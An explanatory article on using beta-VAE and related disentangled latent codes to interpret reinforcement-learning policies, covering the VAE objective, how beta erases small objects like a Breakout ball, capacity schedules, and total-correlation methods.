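# Disentangled latent representations for interpreting reinforcement-learning policies, and the limits of beta-VAE methods

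## Policies, autoencoders and the idea of a readable code

A disentangled latent representation is a short list of numbers that describes an observation, such as a video frame, with each number tracking only one property of the scene. In reinforcement learning, neural networks turn images into actions through internal values that are hard to interpret. A person who can't make sense of ten thousand activations might understand ten numbers that represent properties such as ball height and paddle position. Researchers usually learn these representations with a beta-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. It is an open question whether the numbers explain the network or only describe its input.

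### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the agent to increase its return, the total reward over time. In Atari's Breakout, for example, the observation is the screen, and the actions are to move the paddle left, move it right, or leave it still. The player scores points by using a ball to knock bricks out of a wall at the top of the screen, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

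The policy is the function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard notation, $\pi(s) = a$ for a deterministic policy and $\pi(a|s)$ for a probabilistic one, where $s$ is the state of the environment. The state-value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Some agents have no separate policy network. They learn an approximation of $Q$ and take the action with the highest estimated value, so an explanation of such an agent may address the action values rather than the actions. An observation may show only part of the state. For example, a single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position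 but not its direction.

### Why the network is hard to read

When the observations are images, the policy is usually a convolutional network. It slides small learned filters across the image, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and repeats both steps on the output until a last layer produces one number per action. Every intermediate result is called an activation. Anyone with access to the network can print all the activations, but this explains very little. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a paper on replacing such networks with decision trees, attributes the difficulty to thousands or millions of parameters that interact in complex, non-linear ways.

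Policy networks are hard to read partly because of their size, and partly because training on reward doesn't push a network to represent separate things separately. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this second difficulty with a thought experiment. An agent earns reward for picking up oranges and avoiding apples, and during training the oranges appear only in blue rooms and the apples only in red ones. The features it learns are likely to be conjunctions, "orange in a blue room" and "apple in a red room", since those are arguably the most efficient for the task, and no unit has to represent the fruit alone. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it explains why one might not expect a policy's activations to match the words people use to describe a scene.

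Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on the problem and finds two large families of methods. The first, with 32 works, uses saliency maps, which lay a heat map over the image to mark the pixels that matter most for a decision. The second uses decision trees; 10 works learn or represent the agent's decisions as a tree from the start, and 17 train a tree to imitate an opaque policy or its action values. Both families have limits when the input is an image. A heat map can highlight the ball without showing which property of the ball matters, and a tree that branches on raw pixels is no easier to read than the network. Far fewer papers use learned codes. The survey places some of this work under "state transformation" (8 works that turn raw states into more readable ones) and some among the imitation trees, where a few methods first extract objects from the image so that the tree can branch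 on something meaningful. Of the 238 works that fall squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt images, called the reconstruction error, and needs no labels. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes the shape as an hourglass, whose narrow middle prevents the networks from simply copying the input and forces a compact description. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Governing Agent's Efficacy*, use codes of ten numbers for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each number in the code is called a latent variable, or latent.

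A plain autoencoder assigns each image a single point in the space of codes but doesn't control how the points spread out. They may form isolated clusters separated by large empty regions, and a code from an empty region decodes to nonsense, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. This matters for interpretation because the natural way to find out what a latent means is to change it slightly and look at the decoded image.

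The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, tackles this by adding noise. For each latent $j$ the encoder puts out two numbers, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The program then draws a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and sets

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j .$$

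The decoder rebuilds the image from the sampled values $z$. Writing the sample this way keeps all the randomness in $\epsilon_j$, so the training algorithm can still compute how a small change to $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would alter the result. The noise also smooths the space of codes, because the same frame gives a slightly different $z$ on every pass and the decoder has to produce roughly the right image from all of them.

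### The lower bound

The training objective is based on a model that generates images in two steps. The model first samples a code $z$ from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal for each latent. It then samples an image $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$, which the decoder computes. A good model gives real images a high log-likelihood, $\log p_\theta(x)$. But $p_\theta(x)$ is an integral over all possible codes, with no closed form and no efficient estimator. The exact distribution of codes given an image, $p_\theta(z|x)$, is intractable for the same reason.

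The encoder supplies a stand-in, $q_\phi(z|x)$: the normal distribution with the means and standard deviations above. For any choice of encoder,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big).$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So $\mathcal{L}(x)$ cannot exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that the divergence here is both the error of the encoder and the gap between the bound and $\log p_\theta(x)$. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore tends to improve both the model of the images and the encoder.

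The bound can be computed in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. Encode the image, sample a code, decode it, and measure how probable the decoder makes the original; Kingma and Welling identify this with the negative of an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second term is a penalty that pulls the encoder's output for each image towards the prior. For normal distributions it is a sum with one entry per latent:

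$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

Suppose one latent tracks the paddle in Breakout, and for a frame with the paddle near the right-hand wall the encoder gives $\mu = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The penalty is about 2.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the encoder gives $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every frame, the penalty is zero, but the latent is pure noise and carries no information about the paddle. Training keeps a latent informative only where it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty. A beta-VAE multiplies the penalty by a constant, beta, usually above 1. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), this narrows the capacity of the code and encourages it to split into separate factors.

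### Factors, disentangled codes and traversals

A factor of variation is a property of the scene that can change independently of the others. Higgins and colleagues think of the factors as the settings a graphics engine would need to draw the picture. For Breakout, the factors would include the paddle's horizontal position, the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, and which bricks are still standing.

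*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) defines a code as disentangled when a single latent is sensitive to changes in one factor but not in the others. Higgins and colleagues also allow a group of latents to represent one factor together, which is sensible for something like the wall of bricks, where one number could hardly encode every gap.

In an entangled code, one latent might hold the sum of the paddle's and the ball's horizontal positions, and another the difference. Together they contain the same information as the positions themselves, and the decoder can draw the frame just as well. But changing either latent moves both the paddle and the ball, and neither latent has a simple name.

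The standard check is a latent traversal. The researcher encodes a frame, varies one latent over a range of values while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoder's output. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues vary the latent from −2 to 2, which covers about 95 per cent of a standard normal prior. If the paddle moves from wall to wall while the ball and bricks stay put, the researcher can label the latent "paddle position". Traversals make persuasive figures, and papers in this area rely heavily on them.

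### Three ways to attach a code to a policy

The simplest arrangement is to learn the code first, freeze it, and train a policy on top. Higgins and colleagues built DARLA this way, training a beta-VAE on frames collected by a randomly acting agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) uses a similar setup for policies that copy an expert instead of learning from reward. The policy receives the encoder's mean for each latent, and the encoder is trained on a mix of expert and random play so that the code also covers situations the expert never reached. Since everything the policy receives about the current frame passes through the code, an experimenter can change one latent and watch the action change. The result would be direct evidence about this policy, but not about any policy already trained on raw pixels. The network between the latents and the action may also be as opaque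 as before, and the frozen code can leave out something the task needs because it was learned without reward.

Yang and colleagues train the policy and the code together. One encoder feeds both the policy and a decoder that draws the next frame. The total objective is the policy's objective plus a VAE objective, whose weight is kept small to avoid disturbing the learning of the task. Because reward helps shape the code, details crucial to play are less likely to be lost. The decoder can also illustrate what the policy receives. The risk, as in the story of the oranges and apples, is that pressure from reward may push the features back into convenient mixtures.

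The remaining option leaves an existing policy unchanged and learns a separate code. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues propose a framework called Represent And Mimic. It learns a latent description of the objects in the scene, then a mimic tree, which is a decision tree that imitates the trained agent's action values from those latents. Of the three arrangements, only this one can explain a policy someone already has and wants to keep. It is also the most indirect, because the policy never uses the code. It can show that a few named features are enough to predict the policy's outputs on the frames someone has checked.

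### Describing the scene and explaining the policy

A code can describe the scene well without showing how the policy chooses its actions, because the lower bound contains the image, the code and the prior, but no actions or rewards. Suppose two policies play Breakout and produce the same frames, one by following the ball and the other by replaying a memorised sequence of paddle movements. A VAE trained only on the frames cannot distinguish them. Its traversals would look equally good for both, with a clean latent for the ball in each case, even though the second policy ignores the ball.

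Using the code as the policy's input makes it more useful for explaining the policy's decisions, but the explanation can still be incomplete. The policy may give no weight to a latent whose traversal is easy to interpret, or it may depend on a combination that no single latent expresses. For example, the quantity needed to choose between left and right is roughly the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is the "entangled" difference from the earlier example. A code that separates the factors of the scene perfectly would spread that quantity over two latents, so the code that best describes the scene may not give the simplest description of the decision.

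An explanation is faithful if it uses the features that the policy's actions depend on and describes that dependence correctly. Accurate prediction is limited evidence of faithfulness, because factors that can vary independently often vary together in practice. When a competent agent plays Breakout, for example, the paddle is under the ball much of the time. A mimic tree could then branch on the paddle's position where the policy responds to the ball's, and still match the policy on nearly every frame of ordinary play. The mistake would show only in frames where the paddle is not under the ball. A good player seldom produces such frames, so an experimenter would have to construct them.

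## What beta does to reconstruction

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced beta as an adjustable weight on the KL penalty. Raising beta leaves less information in the latent code, and small objects tend to disappear from the reconstruction first, including some that matter a great deal to a player.

### The objective as a trade

Higgins and colleagues start from a limit on the code. They look for the encoder and decoder that reconstruct images best while the KL divergence from the prior stays under a ceiling $\kappa$:

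$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) < \kappa .$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a ceiling like this into a charge on every unit used. The multiplier is beta, and the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

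At $\beta = 1$ this is the evidence lower bound.

The average of the KL term over all images is the rate, $R$. It is related to the information in the code by the identity

$$R = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The last term can't be negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the information that the code carries about the image. If $D$ stands for the average of $-\log p_\theta(x|z)$, the cost of imperfect reconstruction, then training minimises $D + \beta R$.

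Beta therefore sets how much the log-likelihood of the image must improve to justify each extra nat in the code. At $\beta = 4$, the improvement must be at least four nats. In an appendix, Higgins and colleagues show that beta equals the rate at which the best attainable log-likelihood rises as the ceiling loosens. On a graph of the lowest possible $D$ for each $R$, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Each value of beta corresponds to the point where the slope is $-\beta$, so raising beta moves the solution towards fewer nats and worse reconstructions.

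Higgins and colleagues expected raising beta to worsen reconstruction, and it did. Higher values often separated the factors better, but the reconstructions became blurrier and some factors disappeared from the code, particularly those that change only a few pixels. On their dataset of simple shapes, the sharpest reconstructions often came with entangled codes. Very high values of beta made the codes entangled again, because they left too little capacity to represent all the factors separately.

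### Why beta values do not carry over between papers

The same paper uses beta values from 4 to 250. To compare them, Higgins and colleagues propose a normalised value, $\beta M/N$, where $M$ is the number of latents and $N$ is the number of pixel values in an image. The last column below lists the values this formula gives for their settings.

| Images | Pixel values, N | Latents, M | Decoder's distribution | β | βM/N |
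|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 4,096 | 10 | Bernoulli | 4 | 0.010 |
| 3D chairs | 4,096 | 32 | Bernoulli | 5 | 0.039 |
| 3D faces | 4,096 | 32 | Bernoulli | 20 | 0.16 |
| CelebA photographs | 12,288 | 32 | Gaussian | 250 | 0.65 |

The effect of a given beta depends on image size because the reconstruction term is a sum over pixels. Doubling the width and height of a Breakout frame gives the paddle four times as many pixels, so drawing it in the wrong place adds about four times as much to the reconstruction error. The information needed to locate the paddle hardly changes, so the same beta is about four times weaker. Higgins and colleagues found that the size of the code also matters, with larger codes needing higher values of beta for the best separation.

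Normalising doesn't narrow the range of the four settings, however. The largest value is about 62 times the smallest before normalising and about 67 times after. The datasets differ in content, and the decoders measure error differently. A Bernoulli decoder treats each pixel as a weighted coin toss between black and white. A Gaussian decoder takes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel and divides it by twice an assumed noise variance $s^2$.

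That noise variance is enough to make beta ambiguous. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, point out that for any beta there is a noise variance and a learning rate that produce exactly the same updates to the networks. Leaving out constants, a Gaussian beta-VAE minimises

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\, D_{KL},$$

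where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image. Multiplying through by $s^2$ shows that only the product $\beta s^2$ affects the solution. A paper with $\beta = 4$ and $s^2 = 1$ and a paper with $\beta = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$ have trained the same model, though only the first would call it a beta-VAE.

Programming choices can matter even more. If a program minimises the mean squared error per pixel value plus the full KL term on 64 by 64 colour images, its author may report a beta of 1, but this equals a beta of 6,144 in the formula above with $s^2 = 1$. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by 65,025 and weakens the KL penalty by the same factor. A reader can learn very little from beta alone, so to compare two latent codes they should look for the rate of each latent in nats and the reconstruction error in stated units.

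### A paddle and a ball in the linear case

Lucas and colleagues study a VAE simple enough to solve exactly. Its encoder and decoder are linear, and the decoder assumes the same noise variance $s^2$ for every pixel. In the best solution, each latent corresponds to one principal component of the images, a direction in pixel space along which the frames' variation is uncorrelated with their variation along the other components. The analysis covers $\beta = 1$, but replacing $s^2$ with $\beta s^2$ extends it to other values, because the best solution depends on $\beta$ and $s^2$ only through their product.

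Take a single component with variance $v$, and let $y$ be its value in a given frame. The encoder gives the latent a mean $ay$ and a noise variance $d$, and the decoder multiplies the sampled latent by a weight $w$. The average cost is

$$\frac{v(1-aw)^2 + w^2 d}{2s^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(a^2 v + d - 1 - \ln d\right).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero leaves two candidates. One has $w = 0$, $a = 0$ and $d = 1$, which means that the encoder's output equals the prior and the decoder ignores the latent. The other has $w^2 = v - \beta s^2$ and $d = \beta s^2 / v$, which is possible only if $v > \beta s^2$. Whenever it is possible, it has the lower cost. For a latent that survives,

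$$\text{rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v}{\beta s^2}, \qquad \text{reconstruction error} = \beta s^2 .$$

If $v$ is at or below $\beta s^2$, the latent collapses. Its rate is zero and its error is $v$, the component's full variance.

As a hypothetical example, let $s^2 = 1$, and suppose the paddle's movement accounts for a pixel variance of 40 and the ball's for 2, because the paddle covers many more pixels.

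| β | Paddle: rate (nats) | Paddle: error | Ball: rate (nats) | Ball: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2 |

At $\beta = 1$ both latents carry information. The code preserves a fraction $1 - \beta s^2 / v$ of each component's variance, which is 97.5 per cent for the paddle and 50 per cent for the ball. As beta rises, the ball's fraction falls steadily and reaches zero at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 4$ the decoder draws the same average ball in every frame, while the code still preserves 90 per cent of the paddle's variance.

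At $\beta = 4$, the paddle stays in the code but the ball does not, even though the paddle's error is twice as large. Whether an object stays depends on how much error its latent removes. The paddle's latent removes 36 of a possible 40 units, while a latent for the ball could remove at most 2.

As $\beta$ increases, components disappear in order of pixel variance, lowest first, regardless of their effect on reward. If the game had a flashing banner with a variance of 10, its latent would survive at $\beta = 4$ and the ball's would not, even though a player who misses the ball loses a life.

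A real ball is harder to reconstruct than a linear component. Every gain in the accuracy of a linear component improves the picture a little, but this isn't true for a small object that moves across a screen. Suppose the ball covers 8 pixels that differ from the background by 1. The squared error is 0 if the decoder draws the ball in the right place and 8 if it leaves the ball out. If it draws the ball in the wrong place, the error is 16, because it misses the true ball and adds a false one. This is the same whether the false ball is one ball's width away or on the other side of the screen. Unless the code specifies the position almost exactly, the decoder has lower error on average if it draws a faint smear or nothing.

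If the ball can be in any of 1,000 places, identifying one takes $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. With $s^2 = 1$, drawing the ball correctly improves the log-likelihood by only 8/2 = 4 nats, so encoding its position worsens the objective even at $\beta = 1$. A 64-pixel paddle with 150 possible positions needs about 5 nats and improves the log-likelihood by 32, so encoding its position improves the objective up to a beta of about 6. These figures ignore the overlap between neighbouring positions and are again only an illustration, but they suggest that a ball can vanish from the code of an ordinary VAE, where $\beta = 1$.

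### Collapsed latents in deep networks

VAEs used in practice are nonlinear, so Lucas and colleagues also measured collapse in deep ones. They count a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below a threshold, here 0.01 nats, for at least 99 per cent of images. They trained networks with 200 latents on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at several fixed noise variances. Collapse affected 90 per cent of the latents at $s^2 = 10$, 27 per cent at $s^2 = 1$, 3 per cent at $s^2 = 0.1$ and none at $s^2 = 0.01$. The total rate rose from 29 nats at the noisiest setting to 696 at $s^2 = 0.01$. These results are also evidence about beta, because raising $s^2$ from 1 to 10 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10, apart from the learning rate.

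On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, the share of the 500 latents that collapsed fell from 81 per cent at $s^2 = 10$ to 3 per cent at $s^2 = 1$, then rose to 33 per cent at $s^2 = 0.1$. The linear theory correctly predicts the broad trend, but deep networks can also settle in poor solutions that it doesn't predict.

Latents can also collapse because the model assumes too much pixel noise. Lucas and colleagues argue that most earlier work blamed the KL penalty. In the linear model, they find that the exact log-likelihood, which has no KL term, already has the same collapsed solutions, and that the lower bound adds no new ones. When the assumed noise variance $s^2$ is large, the model can account for the ball's movement as noise, without using a latent. Letting training adjust $s^2$ along with everything else removes this problem in the linear case, but helped only partly in the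 deep networks. On MNIST, the learned noise variance ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 from every starting value, but 74 per cent of latents collapsed when it started at 10 and 27 per cent when it started at 0.001.

Some collapse is useful, because researchers usually give the encoder more latents than the scene has factors, and the surplus latents can be ignored once they collapse. In the 2D shapes experiment, Higgins and colleagues could tell the informative latents from the rest by their KL values. But traversing a latent with zero rate produces no visible change, whether the scene had nothing left to encode or the penalty kept the encoder from representing the ball. Telling these cases apart requires comparing reconstructions with the original frames and checking specifically for the objects that matter in the game. The average error over the whole image won't reveal the difference, because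 the ball contributes so little to it.

### Raising the capacity during training

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder's mean is the signal and its standard deviation is the noise. To send more information, the encoder must spread the means of different images further apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the KL term. When beta weights that term heavily, the codes of different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes receives a code that could have come from either of two images.

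Confusing the codes of two images increases reconstruction error least when the images are nearly the same, pixel for pixel. As *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* explains, training therefore gives similar images nearby codes, which makes traversals smooth. It can also give nearly the same code to frames that a player must tell apart. For example, a Breakout frame in which the paddle is about to hit the ball may differ by only a handful of pixels from one in which the ball has just slipped past.

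The paper also tracks which factors a code includes as its capacity grows. The experiment used dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. A simplified model received the true factors through noisy channels and had to reconstruct the image, while the experimenters raised the total rate from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, the model transmitted only horizontal and vertical position. It began to transmit size at around 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the correct size by 7.3 nats, the correct shape by 15.4 and the correct rotation by 23.8. This order fits the linear example, since an error of a few pixels in position damages the picture more than an error in rotation.

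This result led to a new training schedule. In place of a fixed beta, the objective has a target capacity $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \gamma\,\Big|\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\,\Big| .$$

The penalty pushes the KL term towards the target $C$ whether it is above or below it. The weight $\gamma$ is large, 1,000 in the experiments, so the term stays close to $C$. For dSprites, $C$ rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA it rose to 50. Training therefore starts at the point on the trade-off curve that a very high beta would give, and moves towards the points given by lower values of beta.

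In the paddle-and-ball example, the paddle's latent would use all the capacity until $C$ reached 1.50 nats. The ball's latent would then begin to carry information, and at $C = 2.19$ nats the code would match the one for $\beta = 1$.

The schedule fixes the blur because it limits the code tightly only while the first factors are being assigned to latents, whereas a fixed high beta limits it until the end of training. On a coloured version of dSprites, the final reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, and separate latents still controlled position, size, shape and rotation. The target is also measured in a clear unit, since 25 nats is the same amount of information at any image size or pixel scale, although scenes differ in how many nats they need.

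Raising $C$ gradually doesn't change the order in which factors enter the code, because that still depends on how much each one improves pixel accuracy. If $C$ stops rising too early, the ball never enters, and nothing in the objective indicates that $C$ should have gone higher. Setting $C$ very high causes a different problem. The penalty also applies when the KL term is below $C$, so once the useful factors are in the code, training must raise the KL term some other way. The model may encode fine background detail, or shift all the means away from zero, which adds to the KL term without conveying anything about the image. The evidence for the schedule also comes from two datasets of easy scenes, with a single shape or chair on a plain background. Neither has a small object beside larger ones, which is the difficult case in many games.

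### What reconstructions leave out in games

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents that saw each frame only as a latent code from a VAE. They trained the VAE to reconstruct frames from 10,000 episodes of random play, without reward information. A second network learned to predict the next code, and a small linear controller chose actions from the current code and that network's internal state. The code had 32 latents for a car-racing game and 64 for a Doom scenario in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player.

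In the racing game, the decoded frames lost detail but kept the essential layout of the track. In Doom, the VAE failed to reproduce details such as the correct number of monsters, which are the source of the danger. The agent still survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task, so the policy evidently didn't need an exact count. This makes the example weaker evidence that VAEs lose what a player needs, but the error still matters for interpretation. Someone who used the code to describe the room could get the number of monsters wrong. Because the controller had no other view of the frame, any correct explanation of its actions would have to refer to the flawed code rather than the monsters on the screen.

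The racing results show a separate gap in the VAE's code, which Ha and Schmidhuber say describes a single moment and has little predictive power. The linear controller averaged 632 using the code alone, and it wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding the predictive network's state raised the average to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the task.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, directly measured which game variables can be recovered from a latent code. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Using annotated source code for 22 games, they worked out which bytes hold quantities such as the player's position, the ball's position and the score, about 300 variables across all the games. They then trained several encoders by different methods, each of which produced 256 numbers per frame, and froze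 them. For every variable they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable's value from the latent code. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others, with no duplicates between the two sets.

The table gives average F1 scores on frames from random play. F1 combines precision and recall, and perfect prediction scores 1. The majority guess always predicts the most common value. The untrained network has random weights. The supervised network learned from the true values, so its score is an approximate ceiling. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues propose, has no decoder. It uses contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to recognise which patches and frames follow each other in time.

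| Variables | Majority guess | Untrained network | VAE | Next-frame prediction | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects (balls, missiles) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects and enemies | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
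| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

For the positions of small objects, a trained VAE did no better than an untrained network. Small objects are hard for every method, including the supervised one, so a fairer measure is how much of the gap between the majority guess and the supervised score each method closes. The VAE closes about 8 per cent of that gap for small objects, 29 per cent for the player's character and 38 per cent for other objects. ST-DIM closes 71 per cent for small objects. The pattern was the same on frames from a trained agent, where the VAE scored 0.14 on small objects, the untrained network 0.13 and ST-DIM 0.41.

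Anand and colleagues suggest, consistent with the linear example, that a model trained to reproduce every pixel is penalized little for getting a few wrong. In Pong, the VAE's average score over all categories was 0.09, slightly below the majority guess. Later work on the same benchmark, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023), also starts from the observation that contrastive methods have done better than generative ones, and it improves on ST-DIM for frames that show only part of the state.

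Pixel loss is probably not the whole explanation, though. The VAE also did worse than the untrained network on enemies and other larger objects, where pixel count should matter less. Next-frame prediction also works on pixels, and it reached 0.31 on small objects. It differs from the VAE because it generates the next frame instead of the current one, which makes movement important, and because it has no rate penalty. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Anand and colleagues also didn't vary beta, so their results show that the difficulty exists in a standard VAE but not how much a higher beta adds to it.

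A low score on a linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the code might hold the ball's position in a form that a linear classifier can't read. In a preliminary test by Anand and colleagues, a trained agent scored 21 in Pong, the highest possible result, but linear probes on its features averaged only 0.09. An agent that never loses a point must use the ball's position in some form. A low score is still a problem for interpretation, because a person trying to read the code is at least as limited as a linear probe.

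Dropping the decoder changes which details get lost. Boxing has a clock on the screen, and an encoder can easily use it to recognise consecutive frames. CPC, an older contrastive method, scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 on the player's horizontal position. The VAE scored 0.03 and 0.33 on the same two measures. ST-DIM, which compares small patches as well as whole frames, scored 0.92 and 0.56. But it doesn't produce images, so researchers can't use a traversal to check what a latent means.

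A more direct repair keeps the decoder and gives some pixels more weight in the reconstruction error. In the linear example, multiplying the ball's squared error by a weight $\omega$ changes the condition for the ball to keep its latent from $v > \beta s^2$ to $\omega v > \beta s^2$. At $\beta = 4$, any weight above 2 restores the ball's latent, and a weight of 10 gives it a rate of 0.80 nats. But someone has to choose the weights, which is a problem if the purpose is to explain a policy. A researcher who gives the ball extra weight because a good player ought to watch it will get a latent for the ball even if the policy ignores it.

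## When factors separate, and why nothing guarantees it

Beta-VAEs often give each factor its own latent, at least on simple images, but a latent that stays active under the KL penalty may still mix two factors, such as the positions of the paddle and the ball. Researchers have traced the separation, when it occurs, to the penalty, the form of the encoder's noise and the pixel distances between images. None of these is defined in terms of the factors, so separation can fail without any sign in the training objective.

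### What the penalty contains

The average KL penalty, or rate, is the information in the code plus the divergence of the overall distribution of codes $q(z)$ from the prior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split that divergence further. When the prior treats the latents as independent,

$$R = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

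The middle term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the latents depend on one another over the whole dataset, and it is zero only when they are fully independent. The last term compares each latent's overall distribution with its prior.

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives a closed formula for the total correlation of normally distributed latents. For two latents with correlation $\rho$, it reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.14 nats at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.83 nats at $\rho = 0.9$. With $\beta = 4$, the penalty at $\rho = 0.9$ is 3.3 nats, which training can reduce by making the latents less dependent.

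Chen and colleagues argue that the total-correlation term explains the success of the beta-VAE. If the factors vary independently in the data, a code with one factor per latent has no total correlation. But beta also multiplies the information term, which is why a high beta erases small objects. Their beta-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by beta. FactorVAE, the method of *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), adds an extra total-correlation penalty to the VAE objective, which is equivalent.

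The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is difficult because $q(z)$ depends on every image in the dataset. Beta-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each small batch of images. FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from artificial ones, made by shuffling each latent's values separately across images. The more accurately that network tells them apart, the more dependent the latents are.

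On two datasets with known factors, Chen and colleagues found that beta-TCVAE separated the factors better than beta-VAE for the same loss in image-model quality. Dropping the information penalty made no significant difference, which supports their view that penalizing total correlation is the main cause of the separation. In these experiments, though, the factors were independent by construction. *Disentangling by Factorising* also states that a low total correlation is necessary for disentangling but not sufficient.

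### Why latents line up with factors

Independence isn't enough to separate the factors, because independent latents can be mixed and remain independent. For example, if two latents are independent standard normals, rotating the plane they span by 45 degrees gives two new latents that are also independent standard normals, and all three terms of the penalty are unchanged.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the whole lower bound is unchanged by such a rotation if the decoder undoes it and the encoder can output any normal distribution. In practice, the encoder allows no correlation between the noise of different latents, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. Programmers adopted this restriction for convenience, but it makes the bound higher for some rotations than for others.

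The reason lies in how the encoder's noise damages the picture. Let $c_j$ be the change in the image when latent $j$ rises by one unit. With a linear decoder and two latents, the noise adds an average squared error of

$$\|c_1\|^2\sigma_1^2 + \|c_2\|^2\sigma_2^2 .$$

Reducing either $\sigma$ raises the KL penalty, so suppose the penalty fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ at 1. The error is smallest when the more influential latent gets less noise than the other, and it then equals $2\|c_1\|\|c_2\|$. In an example by Rolínek and colleagues, the squared lengths of $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 50 and 3, and the error is 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, they are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error is 52.4. The error rises because both latents now affect the image strongly, so much noise in either one would distort it.

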